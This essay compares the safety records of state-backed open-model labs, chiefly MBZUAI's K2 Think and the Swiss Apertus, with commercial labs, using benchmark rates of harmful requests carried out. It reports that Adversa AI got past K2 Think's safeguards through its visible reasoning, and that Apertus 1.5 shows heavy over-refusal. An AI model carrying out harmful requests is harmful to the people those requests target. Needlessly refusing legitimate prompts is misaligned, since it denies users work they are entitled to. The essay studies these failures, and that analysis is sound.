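Abu Dhabi's government funds two developers of open models, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In the model card for Falcon 180B, a large model released in 2023, the institute advised users to add guardrails before using the model in production. The Swiss team took a similar position in 2025.

MBZUAI published more about safety when it released K2 Think, a reasoning model it developed with the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, in September 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the technical report gives the model 0.89 for staying safe over a long conversation, 0.83 for refusing high-risk content, 0.72 for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. The university therefore knew about the model's weak points when it released it.

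Soon after K2 Think's launch, the security company Adversa AI reported that it had got past the model's safeguards. It attributed this partly to how much of the model's reasoning is shown to users, which MBZUAI had promoted as transparency. The model's openness let outsiders check the university's safety claims quickly, but it also made the model easier to misuse.

### One test for public and commercial models

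Comparing these labs with Anthropic or OpenAI would mix up the effects of ownership and capability. The first Apertus report allows a fairer comparison, because EPFL and its partners gave 20 open models of modest size the same set of harmful requests, some worded to get around refusals. They grouped the results by how open each model was, and the table regroups them by who backs the developer.

| Model family | Who stands behind it | Harmful requests carried out |
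|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM (two models) | EU-funded consortium | 6.0–8.0% |
| ALLaM | Saudi government | 7.0% |
| Salamandra | Spanish public supercomputing centre | 14.5% |
| K2-Chat | MBZUAI and partners | 24.1% |
| Apertus (two models) | Swiss public universities | 31.9–35.2% |
| Minerva | Italian public university | 33.9% |
| Teuken | Consortium funded by the German government | 45.3% |
| Qwen (three models) | Alibaba | 10.6–16.2% |
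| Llama (two models) | Meta | 38.1–38.8% |
| Gemma (two models) | Google | 42.2–49.4% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 51.1% |

(The table leaves out three models from a non-profit institute and an open project led by a university in the United States.)

If each model family counts once, the state-backed models carried out about 24 per cent of the harmful requests on average and the commercial ones about 37 per cent. I think this is only weak evidence in favour of state backing, because there are only four companies and the differences within each group are much bigger than the difference between the averages. Without Hugging Face's very small model, the commercial average falls to about 32 per cent.

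A low figure may also mean that a model is incompetent. The smaller EuroLLM has the best score in the table, but it got only 51.5 per cent on a test of recognising implied hostility towards groups of people, where guessing would get about 50. It may be good at refusing, or it may often fail to write anything harmful enough to count.

Alibaba's good results may be partly due to Chinese law. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in China, it has to test whether the chatbot refuses a large bank of forbidden questions. Most of these concern politics and other content the state wants to control, but training a chatbot to refuse them may also make it more likely to refuse other kinds of harmful request.

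By 2026 Alibaba, a company with many paying customers, was further ahead of the Swiss team. On a later run of the same test, reported by EPFL, the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 carried out 26.5 per cent of the harmful requests and the larger one 29.1 per cent, both improvements on the first generation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which is about as big as the smaller Apertus, carried out 1.6 per cent. A Llama model from Meta, also a commercial lab, did worse than both Apertus models, at 39.2 per cent.

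The Swiss team's improvement came with more needless refusals. The smaller Apertus 1.5 now refuses 81.5 per cent of a set of difficult prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 3.6 per cent early in its training. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the rate of needless refusals is lower, but the team lists excessive caution among the model's limitations. A company's customers would probably complain about a chatbot like this. A public lab can tolerate more complaints, at least until people stop using its model.

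### Why the records are hard to compare

The biggest difficulty is Apertus's limited capability. A researcher at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The Apertus team says the model's main defence against malicious use is "capability limitations, rather than alignment".

Comparing labs directly by which safety steps they skip can be misleading. Suppose two labs each skip a test when the gain exceeds the expected loss, and each would gain 2 by skipping it and lose 200 in an accident. If the first lab's model is weak, skipping the test might raise the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.2, so the lab skips it. If the second lab's model is powerful, skipping the test might raise the chance by 2 percentage points, for an expected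 loss of 4, so the lab runs it. The second lab looks more responsible, but both followed the same rule with the same values.

The Swiss lab has also faced less pressure than most. EPFL doesn't mean Apertus to compete with frontier models, so the team has little to gain from finishing a few weeks sooner. Its record is better evidence about public labs that are not in a race than about the Korean teams, which have to beat one another every six months. Still, some users compared Apertus with commercial chatbots within weeks of its launch and called it "unusable". If such complaints began to threaten its funding, the team might find it harder to stay out of the competition.

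Limited resources can also affect safety testing. The Apertus team shares its supercomputer with other scientists, and for about two weeks in the middle of the project another job needed the whole machine during working hours. The larger model's training run stopped before it had used all the planned images and audio. When a lab like this omits a safety test, it may have run out of computing time or staff, which is rarely the reason at the leading commercial labs.

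The largest commercial labs also have more users than state-backed labs. Apertus has passed four million downloads, but Swissinfo points out that downloads don't necessarily mean use. More than a billion people use AI, most of them through a few companies' products, and they find faults that no evaluator thought to look for. Those companies therefore have longer public lists of failures and more information to help correct them.

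The Swiss team gives away its model's weights, so it has to do more of its safety work before release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and tighten the safeguards the next day, but the Swiss team can only ask people to accept its rules before they download the model. Comparing its monitoring with OpenAI's would therefore make little sense. Meta and Alibaba, which also give away weights, are better comparisons.

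National law also affects the labs' safety records. The Swiss team trained Apertus only on openly available data and removed material whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it, even if they asked after the data had been collected. The team wanted to follow Swiss and European standards, and it voluntarily published a document under the EU's code of practice. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme that has adapted Apertus, told Swissinfo that giving up such data affects performance. The team accepted a weaker model to respect other people's rights, which a lab in a close race might not do. But this is only weak evidence about whether it would also accept a delay because of a dangerous capability.

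A shared index could help with some of these problems by grading labs of similar capability on the same questions. The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers only companies. The AI Accountability Lab's grades include a public lab, and the EU template behind them also applies to companies, but they measure how well a developer describes its training data. To compare public and commercial labs on safety, an index would need to cover their tests, their outside evaluators and their power to stop a release.

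### Openness and caution

Apertus shows why a lab's openness and its caution need to be judged separately, though people often treat the first as a sign of the second. Its developers published almost everything about the model, including the charter of values that guided its training. They withheld the criteria for their manual evaluation because these could help someone with bad intentions, and they provide the full review only on request. Withholding this material was the cautious choice, but it means readers have to ask the team for the review to judge whether it was rigorous.

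Publishing a model's weights is a decision about safety. For a weak model, it does little harm and lets outsiders find problems, as they did with K2 Think. But publishing the weights of a model that could help someone attack a power grid would be very reckless, despite the openness. A lab can also be cautious while keeping its weights secret, as Anthropic was when it delayed its next training run to work on safety.

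Withholding a model is probably the clearest sign of caution, and none of the state-backed labs described here is known to have done it. The Swiss team considered whether to withhold each generation of Apertus and released both, which was reasonable given what it had found. It has not yet had to respond to a worse result. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, and if its evaluators find a serious danger in it, they will have to recommend against releasing a model that the project has already promised to the public.
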